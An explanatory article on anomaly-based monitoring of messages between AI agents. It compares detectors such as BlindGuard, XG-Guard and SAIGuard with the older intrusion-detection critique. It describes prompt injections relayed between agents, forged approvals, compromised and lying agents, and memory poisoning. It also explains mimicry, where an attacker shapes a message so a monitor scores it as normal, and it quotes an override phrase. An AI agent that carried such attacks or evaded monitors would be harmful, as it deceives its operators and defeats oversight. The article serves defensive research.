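# Limits of anomaly-based monitoring for messages between AI agents

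## What passes between AI agents and how a baseline of it is built

Anomaly-based monitoring is a security technique that learns what normal activity in a computer system looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Network administrators have used it to detect intruders for decades. More recently, researchers and cloud providers have adapted it to the messages that AI agents send each other. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and exchanging messages. A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task by sending each other messages, any of which can carry an attack. Anomaly-based monitoring relies on attacks looking different from ordinary traffic, and whether they do depends largely on what the monitor measures.

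Such systems are rarer in practice than the amount of research might suggest. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, asked online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups how they were using agents in mid-2026. Many ran several agents, but few connected them by design. The exceptions were coding tools, where one agent hands sub-tasks to parallel workers, and some tightly restricted systems for documents or customer queries. In these restricted systems, work moves through a series of stages, often with only one agent active at a time.

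### Requests, results and delegated work

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025 and that more than 150 organisations now support, gives the clearest picture of what agents exchange. It has four basic objects, described in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An agent card describes an agent, its skills and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state (such as "working" or "completed"). A message holds text, files or structured data, and an artifact is the output of a task. According to the A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A*, messages carry instructions, context, questions, answers and status updates, while artifacts carry finished results.

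The standard is meant to let one agent delegate part of its job to another, which may pass some of that work on to a third. The delegating agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. A monitor at the boundary between two companies cannot see them either and can observe only the traffic.

Each message also has metadata, which is information other than its text, such as the sender, recipient, time, length and tool requested. Google Cloud's developer reference page *Message* lists an identifier for the message, identifiers for the conversation and the task, and a field for the sender's role. A monitor can log all of this without reading the content. But it will miss some of what agents tell each other, because agents can also influence one another by writing to a shared file or database, which Reid and colleagues count as a link like any other.

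### How a message becomes manipulative

Manipulation here means sending content to make the receiving agent act against the interests of those it works for. It often begins outside the system. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In a system with several agents, the agent that reads the material can pass the planted text to another agent, which may then do the damage.

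Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a small system to observe this. A supervisor routes each task to a researcher, then to a validator, then to an executor that can change a real database. In one experiment, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval and confidence score, and the validator saw only the researcher's summary. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery made it so cautious that it also rejected about half of the legitimate ones.

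Other experiments have found agents easier to fool. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for injections passed between agents, and 28% for cascading ones, where a single compromised agent brings down the whole system. The attacks it catalogues leave different traces for a monitor to detect. One floods the receiving agent with text until its original instructions drop out of view, which shows up in message length. Another gets an agent to request work from agents outside the intended chain, which shows up in the record of which agents message each other. An instruction hidden in a reply of ordinary length to the usual recipient may not show up in either measure.

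An attacker can also take over an agent outright. When Safin and colleagues replaced their validator with a routine that forges approvals, every unsafe task went through in the version without separate authorisation checks. Cryptographic signatures are the standard defence against impersonation because they prove which agent sent a message. OWASP (2025), a body that catalogues software security risks, lists spoofed messages between agents among its top ten risks for agent systems. But as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, signatures offer no protection when the signer itself is compromised.

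Some manipulation contains no instruction, only a false fact. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents had to pool scattered evidence to work out what had happened, and one agent holding key evidence lied. Honest agents adopted the false evidence and could go on relaying it after the liar had left. A monitor that checks for misbehaving senders would then find none, because the false message comes from an honest agent doing its job.

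### A baseline for three agents

A company might use three agents to process invoices. The first reads each incoming invoice and writes a summary with the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The second checks the summary against the company's purchase orders, and the third pays the invoice. To detect unusual messages from the first agent to the second, the company needs a baseline, a statistical description of normal traffic learned from past traffic.

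It starts by choosing something to measure, say the number of words in each message. Then it records traffic over a training period, which for computer networks is typically days and sometimes weeks, according to the US standards agency NIST in its 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. Ideally this traffic contains no attacks; the guide warns that malicious activity often slips into it. Suppose the messages average 120 words with a standard deviation of 30, the standard deviation being a measure of how far individual messages typically stray from the average. Each new message then gets an anomaly score, a number saying how far it lies from the baseline:

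anomaly score = |words in the message − 120| ÷ 30

The company also needs a threshold, the score above which a message triggers an alarm, and picks 3. Any message shorter than 30 words or longer than 210 now triggers one. If message lengths followed a bell curve, about one harmless message in 370 would trigger a false alarm. Real lengths tend to have a long tail of wordy messages, so the true rate would probably be higher.

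A message summarising a genuine invoice with an unusual number of items runs to 260 words. It scores 140 ÷ 30, or 4.7, and raises a false alarm. Another message summarises a fraudster's copy of a regular supplier's invoice, identical except for the bank account. It is 130 words long, so it scores 0.3 and passes, and the company pays the fraudster.

To catch the second message, the company would have to set the threshold below 0.33, and on the bell curve roughly three quarters of harmless messages would then raise an alarm. The detector misses the fraud because a false account number is as long as a true one. A baseline that recorded which account each supplier normally uses would have flagged it, but somebody has to think of that feature beforehand, and it would also raise false alarms because suppliers sometimes change banks.

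The fraudster in this example got past the detector by luck. One who knew about the word count could have deliberately kept to about 120 words. Shaping an attack so that the detector scores it as normal is called mimicry. The company's normal traffic will also change over time, which is called drift. For example, if the company takes on suppliers with longer invoices, the average may rise to 160 words. A fixed baseline, learned once and kept, would still compare messages with the old average of 120, while an adaptive baseline, re-estimated from recent traffic, would adjust to the new one.

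### Richer features

Proposed monitors measure more than word count. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) computes 35 numbers for each agent's part in a run, including its duration, the gaps between steps, the amount of text in and out, the number of different tools, failed tool calls, and how varied the sequence of actions is. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, recommends tracking message rates, response times, errors for each pair of agents, and changes in who talks to whom. Graph-based detectors, such as the one in *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), treat agents as points and messages as links, and look for unusual points or links. In the invoice system, a message sent straight from the reading agent to the paying agent would stand out whatever its length, as would a call to the payment tool before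 the check had finished.

Designers take account of meaning by using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) summarises the theme of a conversation as an embedding and scores each agent by its distance from it. That should help when an agent in a discussion of invoices starts asking for passwords. It is unlikely to help with the false bank account, since two summaries that differ in a few digits have almost the same embedding.

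With dozens or hundreds of numbers per message, a simple average and standard deviation are no longer enough. Solomon and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. They train it only on harmless runs, so it should rebuild familiar activity well and unfamiliar activity badly, and they use the rebuilding error as the anomaly score. *SAIGuard* (2026) works the same way and sets its thresholds from the errors on harmless runs alone. Solomon and colleagues chose theirs using runs of which half were known failures, which gives the detector some help that a company facing a new kind of attack would not have.

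### Right and wrong alarms

A detector's verdict on any item can turn out in four ways.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Harmless | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

The 260-word invoice summary was a false positive and the 130-word one a false negative. The usual measures are ratios based on counts of such outcomes. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of manipulated items that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms raised by manipulated items, and the base rate is the share of all items that are manipulated.

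In one test by Solomon and colleagues, three agents analysed home inspection reports, and the attack poisoned the database they relied on. The detector that used embeddings flagged about 71 of 100 poisoned runs and 28 of 100 harmless ones, which gives a detection rate of 71%, a false-positive rate of 28% and a precision of 72% (71 of 99 alarms). The detector that used timing, lengths and tool counts caught 80% of the attacks, but only because it flagged most runs, including 75% of the harmless ones. The poison was in the text and hardly affected those features. Against a different attack, which lured agents into following one deceptive link after another, the same kind of detector caught 97% with a false-positive rate of 9%.

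The base rate in these tests was one half. Real traffic contains far less manipulation, which lowers precision even if the other two rates stay the same. What counts as an item also matters, and here it was a whole run of the system. Safin and colleagues count tasks, and their false-positive rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the system blocked.

All these figures except the base rate change with the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The two invoice messages are one such pair, and the word count ranks them wrongly, scoring the attack 0.3 and the harmless message 4.7.

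### Matching known attacks and judging content

Two other methods often run alongside anomaly detection and are easily confused with it. One, pattern matching, compares traffic with a list of known attacks. NIST's guide, which calls the patterns signatures, gives the example of a filter that stops an email attachment named "freepics.exe" but lets "freepics2.exe" through. A filter on agent messages might look for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword in seconds. Pattern matching works very well on known attacks but poorly on new ones, whereas a baseline requires only a record of normal traffic.

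The other method is to have a language model judge the message. Safin and colleagues placed such a judge, which they call an observer, between their researcher and their validator, and instructed it to cut any claim that another agent had already approved the task. It removed the forged approval in 97% of the attacked runs and cut nothing from clean text. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. However, with the suspicious claim gone, the validator approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, which the authorisation checks then stopped. The observer worked from a written description of forged approvals rather than a baseline, so it depended on its designers having foreseen that kind of attack.

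Judging with a language model is also slow. On the poisoned database, a judge running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, took almost eight seconds per decision, while the embedding detector of Solomon and colleagues took about 0.03 seconds. The judge caught 89% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 30%. A newer model would presumably judge better.

Designers mix the methods, so the labels can mislead. He et al. describe their system as anomaly detection, but a language model applying security policies makes much of the decision, so the system is at least partly a judge. Reading for meaning also doesn't settle every case. The 130-word invoice summary contains a plausible supplier, amount and account number, so a judge could not tell that the account was false unless it could look up the real one.

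## The case for baselines: catching attacks nobody has seen before

Pattern matching and language-model judges mostly catch attacks that somebody has foreseen. Supporters of baselines object that defenders who rely on these methods will always lag behind new attacks. If attackers have to make a system do something it does not ordinarily do, a baseline of its normal behavior should reveal the change even when the method is new.

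### Profiles of normal use

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who published a general model of intrusion detection in 1987. Denning hypothesized that breaking into a computer system involves using it abnormally. Someone guessing passwords causes a burst of failed logins. Someone with a stolen password may log in at an odd hour and browse directories that the real owner never opens. A monitor can flag either pattern without any information about which weakness the intruder exploited.

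A monitor built on Denning's model keeps statistical profiles of each user's normal activity, such as the number of failed logins in a day. When a new entry appears in the system's log, the monitor finds the matching profile, checks whether the value falls within the expected range, updates the profile and reports any anomaly. The range can be set as in the invoice example, as the average plus or minus some number of standard deviations. This limits false alarms for any distribution of data, because by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1/d² of values can lie d or more standard deviations from the average. If the monitor checks message lengths with a threshold of 3, at most one harmless message in nine would raise a false alarm. This bound is loose, since the figure for a bell curve is one in 370, and it holds only while the average and standard deviation stay the same.

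The model isn't specific to one type of computer, weakness or attack, so it is easy to apply to AI agents. Agents take the place of users, and messages and tool calls take the place of log entries.

### Short runs of system calls

People are hard to profile this way because they change projects, work late and go on holiday. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled programs instead. They recorded system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. A program follows its code, so the same short sequences of calls keep recurring.

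Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, illustrate the method with a program that reads two files. It makes 11 calls: fstat, open, lseek, read, read, close, fstat, open, lseek, read, close. (Fstat looks up a file's details, and lseek moves to a position inside it.) Sliding a window of four calls along this record gives eight runs. One of them occurs twice, so the monitor stores seven. Afterwards it counts the runs that are not in its store:

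| What the program does | System calls | Runs never seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file as in training | fstat, open, lseek, read, read, close | 0 of 3 |
| Overwrites a file | fstat, open, lseek, write, close | 2 of 2 |
| Reads a longer file | fstat, open, lseek, read, read, read, close | 2 of 4 |

If an intruder had taken over the program to overwrite a file, the monitor would have detected the attack, even without a rule that writing was dangerous. The longer file causes a false alarm, which a more varied training period would have prevented.

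The 1996 version of the method was less strict than the later one, which stored whole runs. For each call, the earlier version stored which calls had come one place before, two places before and so on, and it accepted any run made up of familiar pairs. The run "open, read, read, close" never occurs in the example, but it would pass because each of its first three calls has appeared at the same distance before a "close". In their first experiments, Forrest and colleagues found that this definition of normal was stable for standard Unix programs. It also detected several common intrusions through sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which prints files.

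Inoue and Somayaji (a co-author of the 1996 paper) later measured both methods' false alarms. They trained the methods on 21 days of records from `named`, a server program that looks up internet addresses, and tested them on another 12 days. With runs of six calls, the whole-run method raised about nine false alarms a day, while the pairs method raised about one every four days.

These numbers are the best evidence that software can be regular enough for a baseline. With 200 system calls to choose from, a program could produce 64 trillion sequences of six calls. In three weeks, `named` produced fewer than a thousand. The pairs method accepts about 9 million sequences for the same program, which explains its few false alarms but also gives an intruder more ways to mimic normal behavior. Other programs were less predictable. Under the pairs method, `sendmail` caused roughly 260 times as many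 false alarms as `named` for the same number of calls.

### Why agents might suit the method

Supporters think baselines suit AI agents partly because examples of attacks are hard to get. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, point out that real attacks on groups of agents are rare and disguised, which means few companies could collect enough labelled examples to train a detector. Attackers also keep changing their methods, and a detector trained on one type of attack may not recognise another.

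Miao and colleagues tested this last point with G-Safeguard, a graph-based detector that learns from labelled attacks. It reached an AUROC of about 0.95 when trained and tested on the same type of attack, in which false records enter an agent's memory. When they trained it on prompt injections and tested it on the memory attack, its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, not far above guessing. Their own detector, BlindGuard, which learns only from normal traffic, scored between 0.73 and 0.79 in the same test.

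That advantage against unfamiliar attacks is the most direct support for baselines. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that when a harmless agent is compared with a compromised one, the detector scores the harmless agent as more suspicious about a quarter of the time. G-Safeguard did far better than BlindGuard against the attack G-Safeguard had trained on, so a company with good examples of an attack has strong reason to use them.

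The other reason for optimism is that agents with fixed roles should behave more regularly than people. An agent that summarises invoices all day has no reason to start calling the payment tool. According to He and colleagues, anomalies are easiest to trace when agents always act in the same order. If a central agent instead assigns the work at each step, the normal order varies from task to task. Reid and colleagues found that the restricted systems that companies actually run mostly move work through fixed stages, which favours baselines for now.

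He and colleagues tried to use this regularity in their monitor, SentinelAgent. One of their two case studies is an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming messages, another summarises them and a third writes replies. A language model works out the expected routes through the system from descriptions of the agents and tools, rather than learning a baseline from past traffic. The designers expected too many false alarms if they treated every other route as an attack, so they had the model propose specific attack routes, which security experts then reviewed and corrected.

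Even so, both attacks in the email assistant followed routes that harmless emails could also take, so SentinelAgent had to check the content as well, for instance whether a reply contained text copied from the attacker's email. It caught these attacks, and another on Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft that can browse the web and run code. He and colleagues do not report how often SentinelAgent misses attacks or raises false alarms. The case studies do suggest that a fixed structure is a useful reference, but an unusual route is neither necessary for an attack nor proof of one.

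### Learning from normal replies

BlindGuard has to recognise compromised agents without having seen any, so its designers make artificial ones. They begin with clean conversations and turn each agent's reply into an embedding. Then they pick some agents at random and push their embeddings in a random direction, by 80% of the embedding's own length:

altered embedding = original embedding + 0.8 × length of original × random direction

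For each agent, BlindGuard gives a small neural network the embedding of the agent's reply, an average over the agents connected to it, and an average over the whole group. The network learns to place unaltered agents close together and altered ones far from them. In use, BlindGuard gives an agent a high anomaly score if its position is unlike the others'. It then flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their links to the rest.

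Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on groups of agents that discuss a question over three rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and passed messages along a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. The attacks were prompt injections, misuse of tools and false memories, and each compromised three agents. BlindGuard's AUROC averaged 0.79 across these tests, ranging from 0.60 for injections in mathematics problems to 0.94 for tool attacks. In the chain, BlindGuard reduced the success rate of injections on commonsense questions from 42% to 24%, while G-Safeguard reduced it to 19%. For memory attacks on the same questions, BlindGuard reduced the rate from 27% to 7%.

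The comparison also included three general-purpose graph-based detectors, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM. On the commonsense injections, they did little better than guessing, and often worse. But on tool attacks, at least one of them equalled or beat BlindGuard in every network. This may be partly because a tool attack makes an agent talk about something else entirely, which almost any detector can pick up.

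The study gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. In this test, BlindGuard always flags three agents and three are always compromised, so for each compromised agent it misses, it flags a harmless one. In the usual set-up of eight agents, a detector that found two of the three compromised agents would have a detection rate of 67% and would wrongly flag one of the five harmless agents, a false-positive rate of 20%.

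A real operator would not know how many agents to flag, so Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold. It did about as well in the chain but let through 16% of memory attacks in the star, compared with 9% before. They also found that in clean conversations, the group's answers stayed about as accurate with BlindGuard running. That is reassuring when all the agents answer the same question, since the others can make up for one that BlindGuard wrongly cuts off. But in the invoice system, cutting off any of the three agents would stop the payments.

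Miao and colleagues also tested a version of BlindGuard without the trained network, which compared the raw embeddings of the agents' replies. On memory attacks it scored between 0.71 and 0.75, while full BlindGuard scored between 0.73 and 0.76. Training on normal traffic therefore added very little there, and most of the detection came from comparing agents that had the same task. Training helped more against injections, in three of the four networks. The comparison is less useful when agents do different jobs, because their messages ought to differ. Even among agents with the same task, BlindGuard sometimes flagged a harmless one for setting out its reasoning in an unusual format.

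BlindGuard at least runs quickly, adding about two seconds to three rounds of discussion that took half a minute. Other researchers have since tested it on an independent benchmark, which a later section covers.

### Looking at single words

An embedding of a whole reply can hide a short malicious instruction among many harmless words. XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore produces embeddings for single words (or parts of words) as well. It measures how far the reply as a whole lies from the theme of the discussion, and how far its words lie from that theme on average. After putting both scores on a common scale, it combines them:

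anomaly score = reply score + c × word score

Here c is the covariance of the reply scores and word scores. It is positive when agents with high reply scores also tend to have high word scores, and negative when they tend to have low ones. A few very strange words can distort the theme so badly that the harmless agents seem to be the odd ones. When that happens, c becomes negative and the formula reverses the word scores.

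Training again uses only clean conversations. The detector learns to match each agent's reply to the theme of its own conversation rather than the theme of another chosen at random. A compromised agent's replies should then look somewhat as if they came from a different conversation. XG-Guard can also show an operator which words raised the score. In one example it highlighted "find the personal details", but it sometimes highlights punctuation too.

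The tests used the same networks, attacks and comparison methods as BlindGuard's, and the detector again flagged three agents. XG-Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to above 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.94 for BlindGuard. Word scores account for part of the gain. Without them, the AUROC for tool attacks dropped from about 0.99 to 0.91. Replacing the formula with a plain average of the two scores lowered it to about 0.48, worse than guessing, so word scores can do harm if combined carelessly. Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard reports no false-positive rate.

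Better detection did not always stop more attacks. For injections on commonsense questions in the random network, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.91 and BlindGuard 0.75, yet the attack success rate was 25% with either. G-Safeguard identified the compromised agents perfectly in the chain network, but about 20% of the attacks still counted as successes. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, because the measure includes wrong answers as well as malicious behaviour. These detectors also act only after the agents have replied. By then a false claim may have spread, and an agent with tools may have sent somebody's data to the attacker.

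### Testing a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* describes a detector that examines each message before the recipient acts on it. Its designers first ran a small experiment in which they planted a tool attack in one of six agents. They represented each agent's state as a list of numbers and compared it with the same agent's state in a clean run. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the combined state of the system changed by 52%. They concluded that a monitor should estimate a message's effect on the whole group, since each agent may look almost normal.

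SAIGuard does so in several steps:

1. It represents every agent's role, memory, tools and past messages as an embedding.
2. It adds an embedding of the new message to the recipient and leaves the other agents as they are.
3. A neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours. The network does this twice, which imitates two rounds of communication without running the agents.
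4. It combines the results into one description of the whole system.
5. As with the autoencoder described earlier, a second network trained on clean runs reconstructs the state of each agent and of the system, and its errors serve as anomaly scores.
6. If any error exceeds its threshold, SAIGuard blocks the message. If somebody has tampered with a message from a harmless agent, it asks that agent to write a new one.

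The thresholds come from the errors on clean runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an error from the median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation on a bell curve. A few odd training runs hardly affect the MAD, unlike the usual average and standard deviation, so it is useful if an attack has slipped into the training data. Suppose five clean runs produce errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. The median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.1, so the threshold is about 1.6. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be more than 6, and most attacks might pass.

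SAIGuard's tests used eight agents on GPT-4o-mini in the same four types of network. They added an attack in which somebody alters messages on their way between agents. The success rates below are averages over the four networks:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19% | 9% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Tool attack | 54% | 18% | 28% | 18% | 10% |
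| False memories | 51% | 40% | 40% | 39% | 3% |
| Altered messages | 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |

The agents also completed more tasks correctly with SAIGuard (90%) than with XG-Guard (80%) or no defence (64%). Replacing a bad message presumably disrupts the work less than cutting off the agent that sent it.

SAIGuard is the only one of these three detectors with published precision and recall. In the test with false memories, it caught 99.0% of the hazardous messages, and 98.4% of its alarms were correct. Its false-positive rate is unpublished, but would be about 1% if three in eight messages were hazardous, as the set-up suggests. Without the simulation, the detector caught 96.7% with a precision of 95.2%, which would put the false-positive rate near 3%. The detector can therefore catch most hazardous messages using reconstruction errors alone, though adding the simulation removes about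 two thirds of the remaining mistakes.

The large lead on false memories deserves some caution. In XG-Guard's own tests on the same dataset, only 2% to 6% of attacks succeeded against it, far below the 39% in the table. Undefended agents also did much worse in the SAIGuard tests, so the two studies evidently ran or scored the attacks differently. Rui Miao and Yixin Liu co-authored all three papers, and the test set-ups are nearly the same. The results show steady improvement on one kind of test, in which a few agents built on an old and fairly weak model discuss a question. It is hard to guess how agents built on current models would change the scores, since they are probably harder to fool but may also write more varied replies.

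### What Amazon tells operators to measure

Cloud providers take a simpler approach. AWS distinguishes between tracing, which reconstructs what happened in a single request, and monitoring coordination, which shows when many requests start to depart from the baseline. To monitor coordination, it tells operators to collect measures such as message rates during normal operation, then let its software look for statistical deviations. It also recommends mapping which agents communicate, comparing the map with the paths the designers intended, and regularly searching the logs for agents that receive instructions from unexpected sources or try to reach resources outside their job.

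AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests collecting data for two to four weeks on how many reasoning steps an agent takes, which tools it selects, how many tasks it completes and how often it passes a case to a human. In the invoice system, this baseline might show that the checking agent passes 4% of invoices to an employee. If that share fell to almost zero, somebody should find out why, even if no single message had looked suspicious. A fixed limit on each message would miss the change.

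The guidance also separates alarms by type. A slow response triggers an automated investigation, a change in behaviour goes to a human reviewer, and anything that might affect security calls for immediate escalation. AWS rates the risk of having no baseline for agents' behaviour as high, and the risk of not monitoring coordination as medium.

This advice comes from a company that sells the monitoring software it recommends, and it includes no detection or false-positive rates. Much of it also concerns ordinary faults, such as an agent that starts choosing worse tools after an update. That strengthens the practical case, since a company that already keeps these baselines to find faults can also use them to look for attacks at little extra cost.

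### Monitoring where the text is private

Nearly everything on AWS's list of coordination measures is metadata, which helps protect privacy, although AWS does not present it that way. BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard all need the text of messages to compute embeddings. A cloud provider may have no right to read that text, or may be unable to because the agents encrypt it. If two hospitals' agents exchange patient records, the provider can still see which agent contacted which, when, how often and how much data it sent. It could notice that an agent that normally requests ten records an hour has started requesting a thousand.

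An operator who sees only message metadata has a reasonable chance of noticing an attack that changes what agents do, like the deceptive links in the tests by Solomon and colleagues. The operator has very little chance of noticing an attack when agents go through their usual steps with false information, as they did with the poisoned database.

Collecting metadata can also expose sensitive information. If a company's agent suddenly exchanges hundreds of messages with the agent of a law firm that specialises in bankruptcy, an observer can guess that the company is in financial trouble without reading any of them. Monitoring metadata still exposes much less than reading every message, and it may be the only monitoring both companies would accept for traffic between them.

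## The case against: what intrusion detection research learned

Network administrators have monitored this sort of metadata for decades: which machine contacted which, when, and how much data it sent. Researchers designed many anomaly detectors for this work, but few administrators used any. Sceptics about baselines for AI agents mostly begin their argument with this history.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why they found hardly any intrusion detectors based on machine learning in real networks. Operators used Snort, a program that compares traffic with patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection was supposed to find new attacks without anyone foreseeing the details, and machine learning was already doing well at translation, product recommendations and spam filtering. Sommer and Paxson concluded that detecting intrusions is a fundamentally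 different task from these.

### Why so few detectors reached real networks

A spam filter learns from many examples of both wanted and unwanted email, so it needs only some features that differ between them, such as certain phrases. An anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic only, so its description of normal has to be complete enough that anything outside it is suspicious. Machine learning is good at finding things that resemble earlier examples, but a new attack may not resemble any. Stanford lecture slides on the paper conclude that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks.

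The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that anything missing from a list of normal things is abnormal. This works for a railway timetable, where no train runs at three o'clock if none is listed. Sommer and Paxson accept that it can also work for a detector if the model of normal is very precise or mistakes do little harm.

Mistakes usually do more harm in security than in product recommendation or spam filtering. A poor recommendation loses a shop one possible sale. A spam filter does real harm when it loses a genuine email but very little when it lets an advertisement through, so its designers can let doubtful emails pass. Designers of intrusion detection systems can't safely favor either kind of error, because a missed attack can do almost any amount of damage and a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Errors are also harder to correct. A spelling checker can clean up the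 output of a program that reads scanned pages, and a person can proofread the rest, but checking a suspected intrusion may take a long investigation.

A precise model of normal is hard to get because network traffic varies so much, from the length of connections to the mix of applications. An obvious remedy is to average over longer periods, but this helps less than one might expect. Sommer and Paxson illustrated the problem with measurements of a local network from August 1989, which counted packets (the small units in which networks send data) over intervals ranging from a hundredth of a second to 100 seconds. The traffic looked about equally bursty at every scale. For traffic like this, the variance of an average over m intervals shrinks slowly:

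variance of the average ≈ a ÷ m^β, where 0 < β < 1

Here a is a constant, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the counts in different intervals were unrelated, β would be 1, and averaging over 100 intervals would cut the standard deviation to a tenth of its original value. If β is 0.4, the same averaging cuts it only to about 40%, and reaching a tenth takes 100,000 intervals. With one-second intervals, that is about 28 hours instead of less than two minutes. An attack lasting ten minutes would barely change a 28-hour average.

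Computer programs are hard to model for similar reasons. *Mind the Gap* (2020) describes malware detectors that missed far more malicious programs in real use than in tests, partly because "normal" is hard to define for a program.

Even a detector with a good model of normal can only flag activity as unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. Ten thousand failed logins to one account could mean that somebody is guessing passwords, or that the owner changed the password and forgot to update a script that logs in automatically. An alarm that a machine's web traffic "did not match profile" gives the operator even less information. Spam, by contrast, needs little interpretation, because anyone who opens the email can see what it is.

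Sommer and Paxson had two further reasons, which later sections take up: researchers struggle to test these detectors properly, and attackers adapt to them.

### Assumptions inherited from a single computer

Four years earlier, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Carrie Gates and Carol Taylor (2006) had questioned Denning's premise that intrusions involve abnormal use. The premise concerned the users of a single computer, and Gates and Taylor thought it might well have been correct in that setting in 1987. Later researchers applied it almost unchanged to whole networks. In those researchers' papers, Gates and Taylor identified nine assumptions, few of which anyone had checked.

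One assumption was that attacks are rare. Some detectors group similar connections and treat the smallest groups as attacks. But on one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each probed at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. A detector looking for small groups could have mistaken the probes for normal traffic. This example depends on counting probes as attacks, and Gates and Taylor acknowledge that some organisations might consider them a nuisance at most.

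Researchers also assumed that unusual activity is usually malicious. A 1990 study traced anomalies on a university department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new communication protocol and a graduate student's project. Another group's 2005 method could detect eight types of anomaly, only four of them potentially malicious. The others included equipment failures, very large file transfers and sudden crowds of visitors to a website.

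Anomaly detection also assumes that attacks look unusual, which fails if attackers can disguise them. Gates and Taylor cite experiments in which researchers found a detector's blind spots and altered attacks so that it would miss them.

Many detectors also need training data that is free of attacks. One group tried to ensure this by keeping only patterns that recurred on three different days, expecting that attacks would not recur. But probes arrive every day, so they could easily pass this filter and become part of the baseline. In Taylor's earlier work, cleaning real traffic to train a detector had taken a great deal of screening.

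Gates and Taylor also had practical doubts. What counts as malicious depends on local rules. A military network may forbid file-sharing programs that a university allows, so the same alarm can be right in one place and wrong in the other. Many designers left administrators to work out what an anomaly meant, although administrators already had too little time to deal with known threats.

Denning had raised some of these questions in her 1987 paper. She asked whether a monitor could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes, and whether a large share of intrusions might escape detection. Gates and Taylor complained that after 19 years the field had not tried to answer her questions. Denning helped them with their paper and reviewed it before submission.

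Both pairs of critics wanted researchers to start from the attack. Gates and Taylor suggested choosing which malicious activities to detect, working out which of their traces would be unusual, and looking for those. A good example from the Stanford slides is a detector for attacks on web applications. One attack sends a program more data than it can hold, so the input is unusually long. Another reaches files outside the website's folder, which takes many dots and slashes. The detector therefore measures the length of each input and the characters in it. The slides question a different detector, which looks for unusual byte frequencies in packets, because it is unclear why attacks should have them. If the invoice company had started from payment fraud, it would have recorded bank accounts rather than word counts.

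### Which objections apply to agents

Gates and Taylor's critique is strongest for open networks and weakest for single computers, where Forrest and colleagues had found that programs behaved regularly enough to provide a baseline. Groups of agents can resemble either. The invoice system is closer to a single computer. It has three known agents and one route between them, and outsiders can reach it only by sending an invoice. Attacks are probably rare there, and the company can list every legitimate link. An agent that accepts work from other companies through A2A is closer to a machine on the internet. It may receive constant probes along with legitimate requests from agents built on many different models, and its operator can't control how any of the senders write.

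Language also varies more than network packets do. A packet's header has fixed fields, but two agents might report the same debt as "Harlow Paper is owed €4,200 by 3 May" and "Payment due 3 May: €4,200, supplier Harlow Paper". Embeddings remove much of this variation, which most detectors in 2010 could not do, but they also blur details such as account numbers.

A company can limit variation in messages by making its first agent fill in a form with fields for the supplier, amount, account and date. A planted instruction is then easier to spot, since a supplier's name that runs to 80 words would stand out. But a rule that limits the field to 60 characters would also stop it, without any baseline. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Networking* (2017), a survey, warns researchers that network operators may already have simpler tools that work as well as a basic machine-learning detector. Strict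 formats answer much of the objection about variation, but they also reduce the need for a learned baseline. A baseline remains useful for quantities that nobody can fix in advance, such as the share of invoices that the checking agent normally passes to an employee.

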